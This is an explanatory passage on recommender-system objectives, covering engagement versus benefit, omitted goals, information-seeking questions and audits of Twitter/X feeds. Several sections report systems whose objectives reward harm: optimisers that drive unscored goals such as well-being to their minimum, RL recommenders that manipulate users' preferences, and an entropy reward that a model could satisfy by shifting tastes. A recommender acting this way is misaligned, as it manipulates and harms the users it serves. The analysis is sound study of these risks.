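An engagement objective can also fail users who have perfect self-control. In the model in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), users always pick the best option in front of them. The failure comes from which options the system shows them and how it counts engagement.

On each visit the system shows two items, and the user picks one or does something else, which has an average worth of 0. Popular items have the same average worth for everyone, set here at 1. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to their fans, a small share p of users, and −1 to everyone else, so their average worth across all users is zero. If one person in a hundred is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 to that person. Each option's worth also varies at random from visit to visit, and the probability that a user picks an option is proportional to e raised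 to its average worth to that user.

An engagement objective can fail users with niche tastes because it counts a click once, whether the item was worth 1 to the user or 99. A user shown two popular items picks one of them 84 per cent of the time. Replacing one with a niche item lowers this to 76 per cent for users who aren't fans of it. Fans would pick something nearly every time, but that adds only 16 points for a very small group. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, showing everyone only popular items maximises engagement, however much weight the platform gives to future visits.

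The alternative, called PEAR, starts by showing one popular and one niche item. After each visit, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the user is a fan. If that probability falls below its starting value, PEAR switches to two popular items; otherwise it keeps showing the mix. When fans are very rare, passing over the niche item once is enough to trigger the switch, and about 91 per cent of non-fans pass over it on their first visit.

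The results depend on how much each visit counts compared with the one before. The table compares PEAR with showing only popular items.

| Weight of the next visit | Change in engagement | Change in users' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

Most non-fans lose a little on one visit, while fans keep benefiting for as long as they use the service. A platform that plans far ahead gives up almost no engagement.

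The size of the gain depends heavily on the model's assumption that the rarer fans are, the more each of them values a niche item. When one user in a thousand is a fan, the item is worth 999 to each fan. The average gain therefore stays at about 1 per visit however few fans there are. If nobody could value an item at more than 10, the average gain at one in a thousand would be less than 1 per cent. The model also has only one niche, whereas a real catalogue has thousands, and trying them all on every user would take far more than a visit or two.

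Besbes and colleagues relax some of the other assumptions in simulations. A simpler policy, which requires no advance knowledge of how tastes vary, shows everyone a mixture for a fixed number of visits and then recommends whichever type the user chose more often. Engagement and benefit still diverged when few users liked the niche items, and for a platform that looked far ahead, the loss of engagement was again tiny compared with the gain in benefit.

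A designer who suspects this failure should look at what the system has never offered each user. One warning sign is that everyone gets much the same list, full of popular items. Another can come from a test that gives a small group of users a more varied list. If average engagement hardly changes but a few people repeatedly choose the unfamiliar kind of item, the average masks how much those few gained.

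### What happens to a goal the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result that doesn't depend on how users choose. It assumes that people care about several attributes of the world, that more of each is better, and that all of them draw on the same limited resources. The system's objective includes only some of these attributes.

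One of their examples is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true benefit is the sum of the four values. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the score, because the others are harder to measure. Here is one path the system might take, with invented starting values for a feed that begins in chronological order.

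| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the midpoint, raising the score also increases the benefit to users, so a team that checked its objective in the first few months would find nothing wrong. After that, the score keeps rising while the benefit falls below its starting level.

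Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute such as diversity were still above its minimum, the system could trade a little of it for revenue and raise the score, so the optimisation would not have converged.

How much this matters depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In the table they stop at zero, but the paper's main theorem covers cases in which they can fall much further and the system can keep trading them away. The true benefit then falls without limit, provided that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns typically ensure that this condition holds, because each extra unit of revenue adds less to the total benefit while what the system gives up for it matters as much as before.

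The result doesn't hold if the omitted goals don't compete with the included ones, for example if well-being rose automatically with engagement quality. It also matters less if the omitted goals can't get much worse, or if the optimisation stops early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that propose limiting optimisation power for this reason. In practice, engineers change the weights, as X's did when replies brought people too much ragebait, so no recommender reaches the extreme the theorem predicts.

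The simplest remedy in the paper is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any rise in the score is a real gain. Constraints on a ranking approximate this in practice. A designer can also revise the score regularly, so that it always contains the attributes that add the most benefit for the resources they use. The designers chose the right score for the start of the table, where a little more revenue adds seven times as much benefit as a little more well-being would for the same resources. By the midpoint, that score is wrong because all four attributes matter equally.

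This second remedy guarantees improvement only if the system never wastes resources and moves only a little between reviews. If it might waste resources, only switching it off at once is sure to do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that combining the remedies reaches the best possible state. At each review, the designer puts the attributes that matter most and least in the score and holds the others fixed. They admit that each part would be hard to build.

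A score that includes every user goal can still fail users if it also rewards a step towards one of those goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that passes through an intermediate state to reach its real goal, then takes a very long time to return to where it can try again. If the score gives even a small reward for the intermediate state, the highest-scoring policy can be to stay there forever. A learning service that rewarded opening lessons as well as finishing courses might have a mild form of this problem.

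The sign that an objective is failing users is a score that keeps rising while measures outside it level off and then fall. Detecting this requires measuring diversity or well-being occasionally, even when neither is in the score. Satisfaction gains that shrink with each launch are an early warning and a good reason to ask when anyone last reconsidered the weights.

### A measure that moves with the system

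In all these models, users' preferences are fixed. But people acquire tastes from what they see, so a system that optimises engagement over months can raise it by changing users' preferences as well as their feeds. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because there is more content for them or the people who hold them click more predictably. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies systems with an incentive to move people towards these easier preferences.

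Preferences change naturally, so it is hard to tell which changes the recommender caused. Carroll and colleagues use two rough baselines: the user's initial preferences, and how those preferences would have developed under random recommendations, which they call the natural shift. They then estimate how engaging the items a user chose would have been to someone with the baseline preferences.

The test used simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. One recommender maximised immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, to maximise engagement over ten steps. A third did the same but was also rewarded for choices that the baseline preferences would have favoured. The figures are total engagement over a session.

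| Preferences used to judge the chosen items | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but it pushed users towards one small region of possible tastes. Judged by their original preferences, what users now chose had negative value. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, though less, so planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem. Using the baselines prevented most of the shift, but engagement was nearly 30 per cent lower than with the long-term recommender.

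Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they say that not every real setting will have this property. The result shows that a long-term objective can reward manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often platforms manipulate users. According to the paper, nobody had measured as of 2022 how much such undesirable influence occurs in practice. Evidence is still hard to get because, as *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes, live experiments tend to be short and simulations depend on their assumptions.

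Even with perfect measurements, it would be unclear which of a user's preferences to satisfy when recommendations can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. The first one he sees scores −100 by his initial preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. Over three or more steps, a system that scores each reaction by his preferences at the time gets its highest total by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring everything by his initial preferences would protect him, but if he had started out as a believer, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely.

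The paper compares eight definitions of what such a system should aim for. Each either rewards some influence that people might object to or is so restrictive that the system should do nothing in many settings. The natural-shift baseline has a similar weakness, since it would penalize a recommender that had slowly taught someone to enjoy opera.

Designers can still look for shifts in users' tastes before deciding whether those shifts are good or bad. They can train a model on past interactions to predict how tastes develop, then use it to simulate a new recommender before releasing it. In the 2022 tests, such a model ranked the systems correctly but overrated the one that shifted users' tastes most. After release, designers can check whether users are becoming more alike or easier to predict, and whether people would have chosen this month's recommendations a year ago. Keeping a small group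 on random recommendations would provide a baseline, but everyone in that group would get a worse feed.

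## Deciding when to recommend for information gain

Random recommendations also let a service learn how people react to items it would never have chosen for them. But this is an inefficient way to learn, because most random items are dull and most of what the service learns from them is useless. A more efficient system picks the item, or asks the question, whose response should provide the most information. Researchers call this exploration, and they call recommending the current best guess exploitation.

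### Measuring what a response teaches

Imagine a music service with a new listener who is equally likely to love opera or metal. Entropy measures how unsure the service is. If p(t) is the probability that the listener is of type t, then

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

This is the average, over the possible types, of the self-information used earlier to measure novelty. With two equally likely types, the entropy is 1 bit. If one type becomes 90 per cent likely, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and if one type is certain, it falls to zero.

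Information gain is the expected fall in entropy from recommending item a and seeing the response r:

information gain(a) = H(now) − Σ P(r | a) × H(after r)

The formula averages over responses because the service has to choose the item before it knows how the listener will react.

Opera lovers like an opera song with probability 0.9 and metal fans like it with probability 0.1, and these probabilities are reversed for a metal song. Whether or not a listener likes the opera song, the service can then infer their type with 90 per cent confidence, so the information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Both types like a pop song with probability 0.8, so a listener's reaction to it gives no information about their type.

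| | Opera song | Pop song |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the listener likes it | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Information gain | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Best expected like rate for the next song | 0.82 | 0.80 |

A service that chose songs only for information gain would play the opera song, and half of its new listeners would dislike the first song they heard.

### What the lesson is worth

Expected value of information counts only the learning that improves later recommendations. Let V be the expected worth of the best recommendation the service can make, given what it believes. Then

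value of information(a) = Σ P(r | a) × V(after r) − V(now)

Before the opera song, the service's best choice is pop, which the listener will like with probability 0.80. Afterwards, it can play the genre that the listener seems to prefer, judging by the reaction, and the listener will like that with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is an improvement of 0.02 for each later recommendation. The listener was 0.30 less likely to enjoy opera than pop, so the service needs 15 later recommendations to make up the difference, if it learns nothing else.

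In practice, the service would keep learning. If it updates its beliefs after every song and returns to pop whenever the evidence cancels out, five later recommendations are enough to make the experiment worthwhile. A listener who leaves after three songs is still worse off for the experiment.

Now suppose that both types like pop with probability 0.85. The opera song still yields 0.53 bits, but its value of information is zero because pop remains the best choice after either reaction. Trying two opera songs can still be worthwhile, even though neither has any value alone. If the listener reacts the same way to both, the service can play their favoured genre with an expected like rate of 0.89, which beats pop. In *Active Collaborative Filtering*, Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin (2012) warn that methods that look only one step ahead can miss this kind of value.

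### Whether the difference matters in practice

Boutilier and colleagues tried several ways of choosing which film to ask a user to rate next. Choosing by value of information improved the next recommendation significantly more than choosing at random, especially when the system had few ratings. Choosing the films with the highest entropy did hardly any better than random. But this is a weak test of information gain, because entropy here measured the spread of everyone's ratings for a film, and a film can divide the public without revealing much about what else a given person would enjoy.

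In a fairer comparison with simulated users, *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) also found that value of information led to better recommendations than two measures based on uncertainty. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the methods differed mainly in how many clarifying questions they asked. Assistants received ambiguous questions and could either answer at once or first ask what the user meant. With GPT-5.4-mini, the methods based on uncertainty were about as accurate as the one based on value of information, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

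There is still a reasonable case for information gain, because value of information takes a lot of computation. The system must work out its new best recommendation for every possible response to every possible question. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) found in simulations that choosing questions by entropy worked about as well as a rule aimed directly at reducing errors, and needed much less computation. This is plausible when nearly everything the system can learn about a user affects what it should recommend, but less plausible when the catalogue's items differ in many irrelevant ways.

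The car-shopping assistant in *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how those differences can mislead. It asks about the attribute that varies most among the cars that still fit the shopper's requirements. If colour were one of the attributes and the remaining cars came in eight colours, it might well ask about colour, even if the shopper would happily drive any of them. This is because the formula measures entropy across the cars and doesn't account for how much the shopper cares about each attribute.

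### Rewarding a language model for becoming surer

Conversational recommenders have to decide at every turn whether to ask something or recommend something. Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, trained a small language model to do this by rewarding it for reducing its own uncertainty. They gave the model the conversation so far and had it list five films the user would like, repeating this five times. They measured uncertainty as the entropy across the five lists, with more weight on films near the top of each list. Entropy is low when the lists largely agree and high when they name 25 different films. The reward for a turn is the entropy before it minus the entropy after the user has replied.

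The method does not require a record of which film the user wanted, which a live service seldom has. It also does not prescribe the form of an informative turn. Suggesting a few comedies and asking for an opinion may reveal as much as asking whether someone prefers slapstick or wit.

Bai and colleagues compared this reward with CollabLLM's, which combines whether the model found the right film with another model's rating of how interactive it was, and subtracts a small penalty for length. The table shows how often each model recommended the target film to a simulated user, and how many turns it took, for two collections of film conversations.

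| Reward used in training | Success, INSPIRED | Success, ReDial | Turns, INSPIRED | Turns, ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.5% | 25.4% | 3.37 | 2.94 |
| CollabLLM | 26.6% | 30.0% | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| Fall in entropy over one turn | 27.9% | 31.6% | 3.07 | 2.75 |
| Fall in entropy over the conversation | 27.0% | 32.8% | 3.05 | 2.74 |

The entropy rewards did at least as well as a reward that included the right answer, which is impressive. But the gains over CollabLLM are small. INSPIRED has only 99 test conversations, so a lead of 1.3 percentage points is about one conversation.

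The reward also depends only on the model's certainty, not on whether its prediction is correct. A turn that led the model to assign a high probability to *Titanic* when the user wanted a different film would earn as much as one that led it to assign the same probability to the right film. A model could also increase its certainty by causing the kind of preference shift that Carroll and colleagues studied.

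### Asking only while it pays

*Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a film recommender that uses value of information instead. The system keeps a probability distribution over the user's tastes and updates it by Bayes' rule. It can ask which of several films the user prefers, or whether they want something funnier or less violent than a given film. It asks the best available question if doing so is expected to improve the recommendation by more than a set threshold. Otherwise it recommends some films, which the user can accept, reject or criticise.

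The system's main purpose was to generate realistic conversations for training other models. Ryu and colleagues produced 100,000 of them, using a language model to rewrite stilted exchanges. To test whether the conversations revealed people's tastes, they had another model pick the better of two films for a user, one from the top quarter of that user's preferences and one from the bottom quarter. Given only a rough profile of the user, the model was right 51.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. One turn of conversation raised this to 57.4 per cent and seven turns to 61.3 per cent, so about 60 per cent of the improvement came from the first turn.

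When two language models simply chatted about films, accuracy peaked at 60.2 per cent after three turns, then fell to 56.6 per cent after seven. Telling them to use ICER's types of question raised the seven-turn figure to 59.7 per cent, close enough to ICER's own that the difference may be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking structured questions at all. The study did not compare value of information with information gain, and its results can't be compared with those of Bai and colleagues, because their model had to name the right film unaided.

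Both systems also choose questions without looking far ahead, although rewarding the fall in entropy over a whole conversation helps somewhat. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal*, tested how much planning several turns ahead helps. Their system had to find one film among 300 within five turns. It succeeded 52 per cent of the time with random actions, 76.5 per cent when it chose the action with the highest immediate information gain, and 81.6 per cent when it planned ahead without using information gain. Combining planning with information gain raised the success rate to 89.8 per cent.

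### Information for the system and insight for the user

Information gain measures how much information the system gains about the user, not how much the user learns, so a designer who wants people to learn things needs a separate measure for that. The opera song gives the service 0.53 bits about the listener, who has known for years that they love opera and learns nothing. Showing an explainer that almost everyone finds enlightening gives the system almost no information, however much viewers learn, because their reaction is so predictable.

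Sometimes a question helps both the system and the user learn what the user wants. Participants in a twelve-person pilot told Tran and colleagues that follow-up questions had brought out requirements shoppers had left out, such as their budget or the type of drive. Someone who realises during such a conversation that they need four-wheel drive has learned something about what they want, but the entropy score would be the same if they had known it all along.

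Exploration is also easy to confuse with novelty, since both involve recommending unfamiliar items. A user may want novelty for its own sake, but an item chosen for exploration is meant to provide information, and it does so even if the user hates it.

Value of information doesn't treat learning as an end in itself, but it depends on how the service defines a good recommendation. If V is predicted engagement, the system will choose questions that help it learn sooner which quarrels each viewer can't resist.

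### What learning costs the people who teach it

Questions take effort to answer. The 26 crowd workers in *Learning to Ask* (2024) answered nine questions per product on average, but said afterwards that they were willing to answer six. Estimates of people's patience vary, with a median of seven questions in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) and twelve in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020). All these people were looking for a particular product, so someone who just wants a film to watch will probably give up sooner.

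Simulated users are a poor guide here. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, list "unreasonable patience" among their known faults. Simulated users may also answer too accurately. The crowd workers in *Learning to Ask* gave wrong answers 12 per cent of the time. At that rate, if errors are independent, someone who answers five questions has a 47 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong. The system built by Ling and colleagues eliminates every candidate that contradicts an answer, so one wrong answer from a real user could rule out the film they wanted.

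The obvious way to avoid asking too many questions is to subtract the burden of asking from the value of the answer, and to stop when nothing is left. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat long questions and long replies as more of a burden. Their assistant also asks less when the user can easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, which suggests that a music service with a skip button has little need to ask questions. Tran and colleagues' assistant stops when no remaining attribute varies much, or when the shopper's replies turn curt. It then groups the cars by something it hasn't asked about, such as fuel type, so that people can compare them instead of answering another question. In the pilot, nine of the twelve participants ranked the results after two questions best, and nobody ranked the results after no questions best. The pilot tested no more than two questions, so it can't show how many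 would be too many.

Some questions are intrusive as well as tiresome. Whether someone is pregnant, ill or in debt may predict a great deal about what they will watch or buy, so questions about these things would score highly on both measures. A system can also probe without asking, by showing a video about debt and recording whether the person watches it. Neither measure accounts for intrusiveness, so designers have to add a large penalty for sensitive questions or forbid them. Ryu and colleagues note that storing past conversations also puts sensitive information at risk, which is one argument for training on synthetic conversations.

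The remaining cost is the poor items that people see as tests. Biyik and colleagues limit it by scoring each question as

γ × information + (1 − γ) × quality of the items shown

Weighting the two parts equally worked well in their simulations, where the information term was the value of information, measured in the same units as quality. If the term were measured in bits instead, γ would have to convert bits into likes, and it is hard to say at what rate. With equal weights, the opera song would then score 0.52 and the pop song 0.40, so the service would play opera even to a listener about to leave.

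When a system tests a new video, the viewers who risk a poor recommendation are mostly not the ones who benefit. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, ran experiments on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. The system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it had to compete with the rest for the other places. X does something similar when it moves a little-seen post up to around fifteenth place.

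This kind of exploration often lowers engagement in the short run. An ordinary test that divides only the users can't detect the benefit, because both groups share any good videos the system discovers. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos too, so that, for example, 5 per cent of users explored 5 per cent of the collection. With exploration, 58.5 per cent more videos later received over 1,000 positive reactions in a week without further help. Over three months, the number passing much higher thresholds, up to ten million, rose by about half. Most of the people who enjoyed those videos hadn't helped test them, and the viewers who were shown the unsuccessful ones got little in return.

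## Checking a live feed against what its users say they want

Google could run that experiment because it controls what its platform shows. Outsiders usually can't change a feed, but they can record it and ask its users whether they want what it shows. Researchers call this an audit. It can show whether the failures theorists predict happen on a real platform.

### How an audit works

An auditor collects the items that a recommender chose for a user and a comparison set, such as the newest posts from the accounts the user follows. The user answers the same questions about every item in both sets. Software can answer some of these questions instead, such as whether a post is angry, but only the user knows whether they wanted to see the post. The auditor then compares the average answers for the two sets.

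In the five-video example, sorting by engagement shows the viewer the quarrel, the accident and the old favourite, whose chances of being worth the time average 0.38. If the three newest videos were the old favourite, the explainer and the dull clip, their average would be 0.53, so by this measure the viewer would do better with the newest videos than with the recommender's picks.

On social media, the comparison also has to account for whom people follow, since someone's feed may be full of angry posts because they follow angry people. A chronological feed from the same accounts reflects that choice too, so any extra anger in the ranked feed comes from the ranking. The user may still like the ranked feed, perhaps because they enjoy the angriest posts from the people they follow and have no way to ask for only those. To find out, an auditor has to ask users about the posts themselves.

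### Twitter's ranking against the newest tweets

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited the timelines of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline while covering the page so that the person couldn't read them in advance. The researchers also downloaded the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed.

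Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see more like it, which emotions its author expressed, and how it made them feel. If they considered the tweet political, they also said how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to one political side, and how it made them feel about their own side and the other.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers varied for the chronological timeline. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

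| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Sadness the author expressed | +0.22 | |
| Anxiety the author expressed | +0.23 | |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | | −0.17 |
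| Reader's feelings about their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological timeline. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked tweets would make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms partly on whether people come back. But readers felt more of all four emotions.

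The last row matters most for a designer. Twitter's algorithm predicted about ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, yet people liked its choices only slightly more than the newest tweets overall. They liked the political tweets it chose less than the newest political tweets, so it presumably chose better on other subjects. Its objective did worst on politics, where people often react to things they dislike.

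Readers' judgements of hostility may be biased, because a partisan can see an insult in a neutral remark. But the pattern was the same when GPT-4 labelled the tweets instead. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats (56 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in a national survey). These differences probably matter less than they might, because the ranking increased partisanship and hostility in the feeds of both left-leaning and right-leaning users.

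### Putting the same tweets in a different order

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third timeline. Each tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The new timeline contained the ten highest-scoring tweets of the twenty or so, with ties broken at random. It had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

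Much of this improvement came from showing people more agreeable politics. Partisanship fell almost entirely because people saw fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side also fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Twitter's algorithm had shown people more from the other side than the chronological timeline did (16 per cent of political tweets, compared with 11), and ranking by stated preference removed that extra exposure, which many people would consider a benefit of the algorithm. Readers felt much the same about the two sides under the stated-preference ranking as under Twitter's.

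This may be true only of politics. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in which ranking by engagement increased exposure to people of the user's own race or religion, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. They suggest people may prefer their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse.

The researchers avoided the problem by putting less hostile tweets first when scores were tied, instead of choosing at random. Ties are common because the twenty tweets have only three possible scores, so the rule affects many of the choices. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. It also doesn't lower the feed's stated-preference score, because it only chooses between tweets that the reader rated equally. But the designer decides that hostility counts against a tweet, so the ranking no longer depends only on what users say they want.

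The test favored ranking by stated preference because it used people's actual answers, which a live system would have to predict from occasional surveys. But it also put that ranking at a disadvantage, because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement. With thousands of candidates, a platform might find civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome.

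### Users' values and the For You feed

People can also describe what matters to them in general, without judging individual posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. The participants, recruited in September and October 2024, matched the country in ethnicity, gender and party.

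A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed on X, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their ranked "For You" feed. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed. Epstein and colleagues then estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of getting from the "Following" feed into the "For You" feed. The results don't cover the posts that X adds from accounts people don't follow.

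The researchers compared these estimates with people's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. People's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm amplified. So people had chosen accounts that reflected their values to some extent, but the algorithm tended to pick whichever of those accounts' posts reflected their values less.

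A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and much closer to no relation than to systematic opposition between the feed and what its users say they want. The algorithm favoured posts expressing obedience to rules, tradition and the security of society, and it held back posts about caring and dependability.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
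| Values users thought it amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and both groups thought the feed suited them better than it did. In a second study, the figure was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The mismatch therefore seems fairly reliable for Democrats, but there may be none for Republicans.

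Replies are one possible explanation. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats replied to posts that fitted theirs slightly badly. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to argue, the system could learn to show them more posts to argue with, and they would then reply to those too. X introduced its bonus for friends' posts, meant to reduce ragebait, nearly two years after this study, so the current feed may behave differently.

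The evidence for this loop is thin. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement, and the researchers had value labels for only 961 actions by 149 people, which suggests about 65 labelled replies. Nobody tested the loop by changing the weight on replies. Epstein told 404 Media that there may just be more right-wing content on X, which fits the paper's finding that the posts with the most engagement across the platform suited Republicans' values better. An algorithm that favoured popular posts could therefore produce a partisan gap without any angry replies.

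Likes and reposts made up over nine-tenths of engagement and went mainly to posts that fitted people's values. The table therefore doesn't support the claim in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, an article about the study, that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. If there is a problem, it comes from giving heavy weight to a rare and ambiguous action.

People's values are also a rough guide to what they want from a feed. Someone who cares most about their family may open X for the football scores and be happy to see no posts about caring. A more direct test is to ask people which values they want in their feed, as Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did.

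### What people lose without the ranking

Platforms defend ranked feeds by pointing out that people use them more. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's randomised experiments, in which people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found similar results on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, they moved a sample of consenting users to chronological feeds. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. The switch would therefore have mixed effects for someone who wants reliable, calm news.

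In September 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters in Australia that when people switch to a chronological feed, engagement can fall by as much as 50 per cent and satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He was opposing a proposed law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. The bill had advanced further in the Senate by 24 November (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out legislation*).

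Constantin objects that less engagement is what the bill's supporters want, since they regard time on the platform as the harm. That is a fair answer to the engagement figure, but not to the claim about satisfaction, which would be much better evidence that people want the ranking. Mosseri's reported remarks include no number for satisfaction, and the strength of the claim depends on what Instagram asked and whom. If Instagram made the comparison with people who had chosen the chronological feed, they may already have been less satisfied.

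An independent experiment found a more modest effect on X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. In this group, moving to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, and 82 per cent of those who moved said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

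The ranked feed was the default, so these people had deliberately turned the ranking off. Their choice of setting expressed what they wanted, but their behaviour suggested the opposite as soon as the ranking was back on. It is hard to tell whether they were better off. The experiment found no significant effect on wellbeing in either direction, but questions about happiness and life satisfaction may be too broad to detect the effect of a somewhat better or worse feed.

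Moving people off the ranked feed had less effect. Their engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could have been chance, and 79 per cent reported using X at least as much as before, compared with 80.5 per cent of those who kept the ranking. This is far from Mosseri's 50 per cent, though the figures aren't directly comparable because X is a different service and Gauthier and colleagues relied on self-reported use. Still, the results suggest that removing the ranking doesn't necessarily drive people away.

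### Why the newest posts are a poor stand-in

An audit that compares a ranked feed with a chronological one measures what the ranking changes. The chronological feed doesn't show what users would have chosen, because it shows people's posts in proportion to how often they post, and nobody chooses posts on that basis.

If someone follows 200 friends who each post once a week and 20 brands that each post ten times a day, the friends produce about 29 posts a day and the brands 200, so only one post in eight comes from a friend. Mosseri likewise argued that companies, brands and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed. Data from X support his point about publishers, since news organisations wrote 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected and 11 per cent of those in the ranked feeds. Some people would still prefer the feed with more news.

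The ranking also affects the feed it is compared with. People follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and Gauthier and colleagues found that they kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off. Writers also learn what the algorithm rewards. Constantin argues that professional accounts post so much because Instagram's ranking encouraged it, and that turning the ranking off won't undo the habit. If both feeds have become angrier, an audit that measures only the difference between them will underestimate how much anger the ranking has caused.

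A ranked feed can also look good or bad by chance when it is compared with a chronological one. In the example of the five videos, the engagement feed averaged 0.38 and the newest three videos averaged 0.53. If the newest three had been the quarrel, the dull clip and the accident, they would have averaged 0.32, and the same engagement feed would have scored higher. The best possible three (the explainer, the favourite and the accident) average 0.58. Comparing a feed with the best available list, as Milli and colleagues did when they re-ordered tweets by people's answers, shows how much the feed could improve, which a comparison with a chronological feed doesn't.

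### What surveys of single posts miss

Asking users about one post at a time doesn't measure what they think of the feed as a whole. A person may want to see each of ten posts about a war, but not all ten in one sitting. They may also like every video in a session and still wish they had stopped an hour earlier, a problem described by Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content.

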